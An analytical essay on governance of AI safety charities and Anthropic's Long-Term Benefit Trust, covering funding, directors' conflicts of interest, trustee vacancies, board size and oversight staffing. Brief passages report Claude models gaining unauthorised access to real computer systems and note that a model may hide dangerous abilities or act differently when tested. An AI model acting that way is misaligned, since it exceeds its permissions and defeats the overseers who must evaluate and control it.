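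The same reader objected that boards are not the only check on a chief executive, since large funders have enormous power over small organisations and often investigate them thoroughly. But funders have that power only when the charity needs their money. In 2024 MIRI received about $600,000 in donations, spent $6.5 million and ended the year with $15.2 million in net assets. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* lists revenue of $22,100, spending of $2.92 million and assets of $6.56 million. Either charity could have kept spending at that rate for another two years without any donations. While such reserves last, the board is the only body with a regular say over the chief executive.

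### Setting the chair's pay

Conflicts of interest inside the charity are the easiest to handle. MIRI's chair, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is also its head researcher and earned $599,970 in 2024. Soares, its president and also a director, earned $236,614. MIRI said that its board looked at salaries elsewhere in the industry before setting officers' and directors' pay, and that directors with a conflict took no part in the discussion or the vote.

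If both men recused themselves, the decision fell to the three unpaid directors. Yudkowsky's reported pay had risen from $188,233 in 2022 to $573,477 in 2023, the first year in which the returns list him as chair, though MIRI had paid another researcher $599,902 in 2021. Recusal would prevent directors from voting on their own salaries, but it couldn't ensure that three people who had worked with Yudkowsky since at least 2018 would bargain hard.

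ARC's independent directors approve its salary bands, which follow an outside survey of similar organisations. Hilton's pay did not go up when ARC promoted him from researcher to head of the organisation.

### When a director is close to a company

Karnofsky thinks major funders can make good directors, because they care about the mission and can risk a difficult conversation with the chief executive. His own time on ARC's board shows that such directors can also have conflicts of interest. In 2022 ARC's directors were Christiano, Karnofsky and Daniel Dewey, all unpaid, according to Give Freely. Good Ventures, the foundation whose grants Open Philanthropy recommended, gave ARC $1.25 million, according to Cause IQ. Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president was another potential conflict, because ARC's evaluation team tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI around this time.

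Christiano also became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, while the evaluation team still belonged to ARC. Even though he held no shares in the company, this was an odd position for the founder of a charity that tested its models.

None of these ties would necessarily have appeared on Form 990, which also doesn't require a charity to record who recused themselves from which decision. According to its 2024 return, ARC's general rule was that directors, officers and key employees disclosed possible conflicts every year and the board reviewed them at its annual meeting. Karnofsky is not among the five directors listed in that return, and the testing moved out of ARC when METR left. Nothing public suggests that either man influenced a test.

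Yearly disclosure is a weak rule for a charity that tests models, because a conflict can arise at any time between disclosures. The recusal that Christiano accepted as a government adviser in 2026 is much clearer, since it specifies the matters he must avoid.

### Publishing a bad result

Suppose an evaluation charity finds that a company's new model is dangerous, and the charity's directors must decide whether to publish the report. Everyone expects the report to cut the company's share price by 2 per cent. The table gives invented examples of how much different directors would have at stake.

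| Director's tie | Effect of publishing | Who gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Kept $500,000 of shares from an old job at the company | –$10,000 | The director |
| Has a spouse with $100 million of shares in it | –$2 million | The director's household |
| Runs another charity that gets $3 million from the same donor, and sees a 5% risk of losing it | –$150,000 on average | The other charity |
| Owns $500,000 of shares in a rival whose price would rise by 1% | +$5,000 | The director |

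A rule against directors owning AI shares would be worth having, but it would cover only the two smallest amounts. A charity would need other rules to cover the spouse and the donor.

The last row also shows how directors' conflicts of interest differ from those on a company's board. A director who owns shares in OpenAI or Anthropic nearly always has a financial reason to favour an early release, but an evaluator's directors may have outside reasons to prefer either reassuring or alarming reports. For example, a donor who gives because they fear AI may be more pleased by an alarming report, and directors whose own employers rely on that donor could come to prefer such reports without noticing. Excluding everyone with ties to the industry would not prevent this.

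### Whose money pays for the tests?

METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. By contrast, Apollo Research, another evaluator, generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price, but it won't accept fees that depend on the result, or miscellaneous grants and investments from those companies. Apollo compares this with the practice of larger, well-established industries.

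Apollo's rule removes the reward for any particular finding, but a company can still hire someone else next time. METR doesn't have that problem, and with more than a dozen named supporters it could probably annoy one of them without serious harm. But it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models, and its work with them depends on their continued cooperation. A company that disliked a report could withhold both.

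These rules cover the organisation's money, but not what a director may own or whom a director may work for. METR promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove, and to do so in its report on the company concerned. This comes closer to covering directors because readers learn of the conflict together with the findings. Other evaluators could copy it at almost no cost, and could add a public list of each director's employer, main funders and holdings in AI companies.

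## Are small boards too thin for the job?

Anthropic's board has seven seats, and the five-seat Trust fills four of them. The OpenAI Foundation has 11 directors, and many AI research nonprofits have three to five. Nearly all of these directors and trustees have other jobs. Critics doubt that so few part-time overseers can know enough, stay long enough or work hard enough to govern a company that builds advanced AI.

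Fan and Nguyen want the law to require AI start-ups to put safety experts on their boards. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who follows the Trust, worries that it has lost knowledge of alignment. The case for small boards comes mostly from people who study ordinary companies. Michael Jensen argued in 1993 that boards of more than seven or eight work less well and are easier for the chief executive to control. In 1992, Martin Lipton and Jay Lorsch recommended eight or nine directors. Karnofsky's limit for nonprofits is about ten. These are all upper limits, so a board well under them can still be too small.

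### One expert per subject

The board of a leading AI developer has to judge at least eight subjects: how models behave and how to test them, computer security, biological weapons, national security, law, finance, the effects on jobs, and the chief executive's performance. Suppose each director knows two of these subjects well. Five directors can then cover all eight, but most subjects will have only one expert. The other four directors can't tell whether that expert is right, and the board loses its knowledge of the subject when the expert leaves. Covering every subject twice takes at least eight directors, and eight are enough only if exactly two of them know each subject.

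Trustees have a narrower job, and AI safety is the only one of Anthropic's four intended fields that they do not cover well. Kingston, writing before Christopher Stubbs joined, thought the trustees were strong on foreign policy and economic disruption but weaker on the danger of losing control of AI, though he noted that Ben Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He also quoted an earlier comment by Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of the Trust, who found it "maybe quite concerning" if the Trust's two AI safety experts had left and not been replaced by people with similar expertise.

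Stubbs's background partly addresses this concern. Kahn reports that he was the first project scientist for a major observatory in Chile and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. He has also written about how to reproduce research done with AI when a model gives different answers to the same question. He can presumably follow a technical argument and notice a weak one, but that is not the same as knowing how a model might hide a dangerous ability from its testers.

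Vas Narasimhan may have the most relevant experience on the board. According to Anthropic, he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he is used to holding back a valuable product until the trial results arrive. But an AI model, unlike a drug, may behave differently because it is being tested.

Committees let a few directors study a subject properly, but they don't add directors to the board. If Anthropic had wanted three non-executive directors on each of four committees (audit, pay, nominations and safety), it would have had 12 places to fill. In October 2026 it had four non-executive directors, so each would have had to sit on three committees. Its actual safety and risk committee had only two members, neither of them an AI researcher.

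Outside advisers can fill some of the gaps. They are most useful to a director who already knows roughly what to ask and who can choose the adviser without going through management. A board with no expert may ask the wrong question without realising it and be reassured by the answer.

### Nine trustees in three years

Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023 with five trustees. Nine people have served on it since.

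| Trustee | Joined | Left | Main job while a trustee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | December 2023 | Head of RAND, a policy research organisation |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | April 2024 | Head of the Alignment Research Center |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 | January 2026 | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity |
| Zachary Robinson | 2023 | January 2026 | Head of the Centre for Effective Altruism |
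| Neil "Buddy" Shah | 2023 | – | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
| Richard Fontaine | June 2025 | – | Head of a national security think tank |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January 2026 | August 2026 | President of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank |
| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 | – | Fellow of the Brookings Institution |
| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 | – | Professor at Harvard |

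The Trust has not had all five trustees since Matheny left. Between its announcement and Stubbs's arrival, it had all five for about three of the 37 months, and on average about 30 per cent of its seats were empty. From April 2024 to June 2025, three people held the power to choose Anthropic's directors.

If each newcomer took the seat that had been empty longest, filling a seat took about 13 months on average. The last two appointments took roughly six and nine months. By late summer 2026 the Trust was down to three members again. Kahn reported in October that Stubbs was filling one of two open seats, so investors apparently hadn't voted to shrink the Trust, a possibility Kingston had raised.

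Some of this delay is reasonable. A good candidate may need months to sell shares in a competitor or to wait out the restrictions that follow a government job. Replacing people also brings in new skills. Bahl and Robinson left in the ordinary way, having "concluded their terms" (Anthropic, 2026).

The other three departures are more worrying. Matheny left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, Christiano to run AI safety at a government institute, and Cuéllar to become an Anthropic executive. People who understand AI and public policy have many other offers, many of which conflict with being a trustee, so the Trust tends to lose the expertise that is hardest to replace. It lost Matheny and Christiano, presumably the two experts Stein-Perlman had in mind, within about seven months.

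### How often are all the seats full?

Vacancies do more damage on a small body, and a little arithmetic shows how much. If a person holds a seat for t months on average and finding a successor takes r months, the seat is empty for this share of the time:

r / (t + r)

With two years of service and six months to refill, that is 6/30, or 20 per cent. If vacancies arise independently, a body of n seats is full for this share of the time:

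(t / (t + r))ⁿ

For five seats, the chance that all are filled is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. The body would have three or fewer members about a quarter of the time, and two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time.

| Average service | Time to refill | Each seat empty | Five-seat body full | Four Class T seats full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6 months | 20% | 33% | 41% |
| 4 years | 6 months | 11% | 55% | 62% |
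| 2 years | 3 months | 11% | 55% | 62% |
| 2 years | 1 month | 4% | 82% | 85% |

Halving the time it takes to refill a seat helps as much as doubling the time trustees stay, because only the ratio of the two periods matters. Refilling seats faster is also much easier, because the Trust can start looking for a successor earlier but cannot make a trustee turn down a government job.

Departures tend to cluster. Bahl and Robinson left together, and three OpenAI directors left within months of one another in 2023. When departures cluster, a body has no vacancies more often than the formula predicts, but it is also badly depleted more often, which is probably the greater danger for a group of five.

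When a trustee's seat is empty, the board mainly loses advice and judgement. On Anthropic's board, an empty seat can also change who wins a vote. If the other three seats are always full, the Trust's directors outnumber the other directors only when all four of their own seats are filled. On the assumptions in the table's first row, that happens 41 per cent of the time. The two sides are equal for another 41 per cent, and the Trust's directors are in the minority for the remaining 18 per cent.

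### A majority for 38 days

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust took a long time to fill its share of the board. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a discussion on LessWrong, the original timetable allowed the Trust to elect a second director from July 2024 and a third from that November. The Trust chose Jay Kreps in May 2024. Reed Hastings, the second director it chose, joined in May 2025, ten months after the Trust could have filled the seat.

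Liddell joined on 13 February 2026 and Narasimhan on 14 April. Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority of the board. Kreps stepped down on 22 May, ending the majority after 38 days.

(Anthropic had not said in February who appointed Liddell. Kingston eventually concluded that the company was probably counting Daniela Amodei, its president, as one of the Trust's directors. loops inferred by elimination that the Trust had chosen Liddell, which fits the four Class T seats better. Careful readers should not have to guess this.)

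Kreps's departure left the board with three directors from the Trust and three others, and Dario Amodei had a casting vote to break ties. His conflict of interest would have barred him from using it in a vote on his own job, but a motion to dismiss him needs a majority, so a three-three tie would still have kept him in office.

The seat was still vacant on 7 October, when loops urged the Trust to fill it. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October and began marketing the shares on 10 November. *Anthropic's Announcements*, a list on the company's website, shows no new director between those dates. Anthropic probably went into the listing with the seat still vacant, though it could have filled it without a separate announcement.

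It is also unclear whether the chief executive kept the casting vote. Anthropic needed a new charter to create the founders' and employees' shares, and loops had expected it to amend the old one again just before the listing. Anthropic could have removed the casting vote at the same time. If it did, the Trust's directors could block a proposal while the seat was empty but still could not pass one.

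None of this shows that any vote went the wrong way, and the six directors may have agreed about everything. But trustees who wanted a reliable majority had five months' warning before the prospectus and apparently did not act on it.

### Five hours a week

OpenAI's nonprofit reported five hours a week for its directors, or 65 hours a quarter. If meetings take 20 of those hours and finance, pay and legal matters take 25, 20 remain for safety. If a new model comes with 200 pages of technical evaluations and a director reads 15 pages an hour, the reading takes about 13 hours and leaves about seven for questioning staff. With a second release in the same quarter, the director would run out of time before finishing the evaluations.

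Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and the next day it began marketing one of the largest share sales in history. The same small board was responsible for the releases and the sale.

The trustees and directors have demanding jobs elsewhere. Stubbs remains an active member of Harvard's faculty and of its committee on generative AI, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). Narasimhan runs Novartis and also sits on the boards of a university, a medical school and a drug industry association. When Cuéllar became a trustee, he was running the Carnegie Endowment, chairing a large foundation and preparing to lead two programmes at Stanford. Such people know a lot and are hard to intimidate, but they have little time to spare.

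Outsiders cannot tell how much time Anthropic's trustees spend on the role. The Trust does not have to make public filings, as loops points out, and no public source shows whether it has a budget or staff. Outsiders can at least see the problem at the charities that report a quarter of an hour a week. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to publish so little.

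In 2025 Anthropic was sending its trustees reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before release, and consulting them on changes to its safety policy. This kept them better informed than OpenAI's directors, who learned about a product from Twitter in 2022. But the company wrote the reports, so unless trustees had time to check them, they relied on the people they were overseeing.

The workload also rises suddenly. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The board was then a director short, and within weeks the Trust had only three members. A body that needs five hours a week from each member in an ordinary quarter may need 30 after an incident like that, and people who run other organisations can't easily provide them.

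A part-time committee can make up for some of this if the company has to wait for it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee delayed several models by requesting information. A committee that can delay a launch can spread its 13 hours of reading over three weeks, while one that only gives advice has to finish before management's launch date.

### Does board size matter elsewhere?

The best-known evidence for small boards is David Yermack's *Higher Market Valuation of Companies with a Small Board of Directors* (1996). He studied 452 large American industrial companies between 1984 and 1991 and found that those with smaller boards had higher market values relative to their assets. The pattern held after he controlled for company size, industry and several other differences. Chief executives with small boards also faced a greater threat of dismissal when performance was poor. This finding may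 be the most useful for a mission-driven organisation, because only the board can remove a failing chief executive.

Yermack related value to the logarithm of board size. In a formula of this kind,

value = a − b × ln(n)

a board of n directors loses as much value by growing from six to 12 as from 12 to 24. Growing from five to nine would cost about 85 per cent as much as a doubling. That makes the result sound more relevant to Anthropic than it is, because few large companies have boards of five, so the formula tells us little about them. Causation could also run the other way if struggling companies add directors.

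Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008), in *Boards*, used 8,165 yearly observations of American companies from 1992 to 2001 and found that company value rose with board size at complex companies and fell with it at simple ones. Complex companies were large, had many lines of business or borrowed heavily. The researchers' explanation is that these companies need more advice, and the benefit of a larger board came from outside directors. When the two kinds of company were combined, very small and very large boards both appeared better than medium ones.

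By that standard Anthropic is complex. Mowshowitz calculates that by the time it filed its prospectus, it had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. The study's findings therefore support a larger board with more outsiders. But the study also found some evidence that companies that spend heavily on research do better with a higher proportion of insiders, because insiders' specialised knowledge matters more there. An AI developer is both complex and research-heavy, and the findings don't show which effect would be stronger.

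The evidence on nonprofits leans towards larger boards. In *Nonprofit Boards*, Aggarwal, Evans and Nanda (2012) found that American nonprofits with more programmes had more directors. Those with larger boards raised more in donations, spent more on their programmes, and tied managers' pay less closely to performance. Many charities recruit directors who can give money or know people who can, so a large board may raise more just because it has more of these directors. That would not improve the oversight of a safety laboratory. Given the link between programmes and directors, we would also expect MIRI or ARC, each with a single line of work, to have a small board.

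All three studies measure financial outcomes, so none would show whether a board had prevented a disaster. But they are evidence against a single best board size, and they do not support the view that five directors are better than nine for a large, complicated organisation.

### What a small board does better

The strongest argument for small boards is that their members find it harder to leave work to others. Suppose a safety report contains a warning that anybody who reads the whole report will notice. On a board of five, each director knows there are few others to rely on and has a 60 per cent chance of reading it all. On a board of 11, each leaves it to the rest, and the chance is 30 per cent. On average, three directors read the report on the small board and 3.3 on the large one, so the six extra directors add almost no readers. The chance that nobody reads it rises from 1 per cent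 on the small board to 2 per cent on the large one.

A director who does spot the warning also has fewer people to convince on a small board. On the board of five she needs two colleagues for a majority, and on the board of 11 she needs five. If directors share a two-hour meeting equally, each of five can speak for 24 minutes, which is long enough to explain a technical worry and answer questions, while each of 11 gets about 11 minutes.

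Small boards also leak less. If each director has a 3 per cent chance of telling someone about a plan to dismiss the chief executive, the plan gets out 14 per cent of the time with five directors and 28 per cent with 11. OpenAI's four dissenting directors kept their plan secret in 2023, but that meant nobody outside the group tested it. A fifth or sixth person might have asked what Microsoft would do.

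These advantages depend on the directors being present and willing to work. They are reasons to prefer seven diligent directors to 15 idle ones, but they don't help a five-seat body with two empty seats, or a board of busy executives who read only the summary.

### More seats, or more seats for the Trust?

Adding seats would give a thin board more depth, because a board of nine can have two experts on several subjects. But at Anthropic it would also make the Trust's majority less reliable. The Trust would have five of the nine seats, so its directors would outnumber the others only when all five were in place. The table again assumes that each of the Trust's seats is empty 20 per cent of the time and that the other seats are always full.

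| Board | Seats the Trust fills | Trust's directors outnumber the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seats | 4 | 41% of the time |
| 9 seats | 5 | 33% of the time |
| 7 seats | 5 | 94% of the time |

A one-seat majority is fragile on a board of any size. With five seats out of seven, the Trust could lose two directors at once and still have a majority. The founders would have to give up one of the three seats they control, and probably wouldn't want to. But a fifth seat would do far more for the Trust's power than enlarging the board.

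Staggered terms spread planned departures over several years, so that a body never loses all its members' experience at once. They would have helped in January 2026, when Bahl and Robinson left together, but would have made no difference to Matheny, Christiano, Cuéllar or Kreps, who all resigned.

Naming successors in advance would help with resignations. The trustees could keep a list of two or three candidates who have agreed to serve and passed a check for conflicts of interest. If that cut the time to fill a seat to a month, all four of the Trust's board seats would be filled at the same time 85 per cent of the time instead of 41 per cent. Candidates would have to stay free of conflicts while they waited, perhaps for years, and some would take other jobs, so the list would need regular renewal. This is still the easiest of the remedies, and it needs nobody's permission.

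### Three experts by law

Fan and Nguyen propose that states amend their corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI start-up. The committee's three members would all be independent directors and AI safety experts from universities, AI laboratories or elsewhere in the private sector. Fan and Nguyen model it on the audit committee of a listed company, which normally includes a financial expert. The committee would review how the company complies with its safety rules, require regular audits, draw on experts inside and outside the company, and make recommendations to the board. They admit that this would cost start-ups money but think the danger justifies the expense.

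The proposal addresses the problem of depth because, with three experts, one can check another's reasoning and the board keeps some expertise when one leaves. Anthropic's committee of two would be too small to qualify.

It would also change boards more than it seems to. A start-up might have five directors, made up of two founders, two investors and one outsider. Unless the outsider is a safety expert, the company would have to add three people, bringing the board to eight. If it kept five seats, the experts would hold a majority.

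An ordinary independence test would admit an expert who left an AI laboratory four years ago and still owns its shares. Requiring members to have no financial stake would exclude that expert, but it would also shrink an already small pool. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, which represents investors, could publish a list of willing candidates, but start-ups would then find their overseers through their investors' own trade body.

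The full board could also reject everything the committee recommends. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and that power is more useful than a third expert. Each state's law covers only the companies incorporated there, so unless most states adopted the rule, a start-up that disliked it could incorporate in another state.

### Staff of their own

Even with more seats and better committees, directors would still have only five hours a week for the job. Five full-time paid staff would add about 10,000 hours a year to the roughly 1,250 that five trustees put in between them at that rate. At $500,000 each, the staff would cost $2.5 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $2.5 million every 20 minutes.

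Cost is therefore not a good reason to go without staff. It is harder to decide whom the staff would work for. Under one proposal, the Trust would employ an alignment researcher who works inside Anthropic, owns no shares in it, reports to the trustees and cannot be dismissed by the company. This would give the trustees their own source of information, which OpenAI's directors badly needed in 2023. A researcher who spent years among Anthropic's employees might come to share their views, so the Trust would have to replace that person from time to time.

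Another option is for at least one trustee to do the job full time. A full-time trustee could interview staff, follow an incident as it unfolds and know which questions the others should ask. But they would depend on the Trust for their living, so a single term of four or five years would suit the post better than yearly reappointment.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has also agreed to host embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work within the company. They could do some of the checking that directors have no time for, as long as directors and trustees receive their findings directly rather than in a summary from management. Any staff the Trust hired would need the same access, because if they had to ask a manager for each document, the manager would still decide what the trustees learned.
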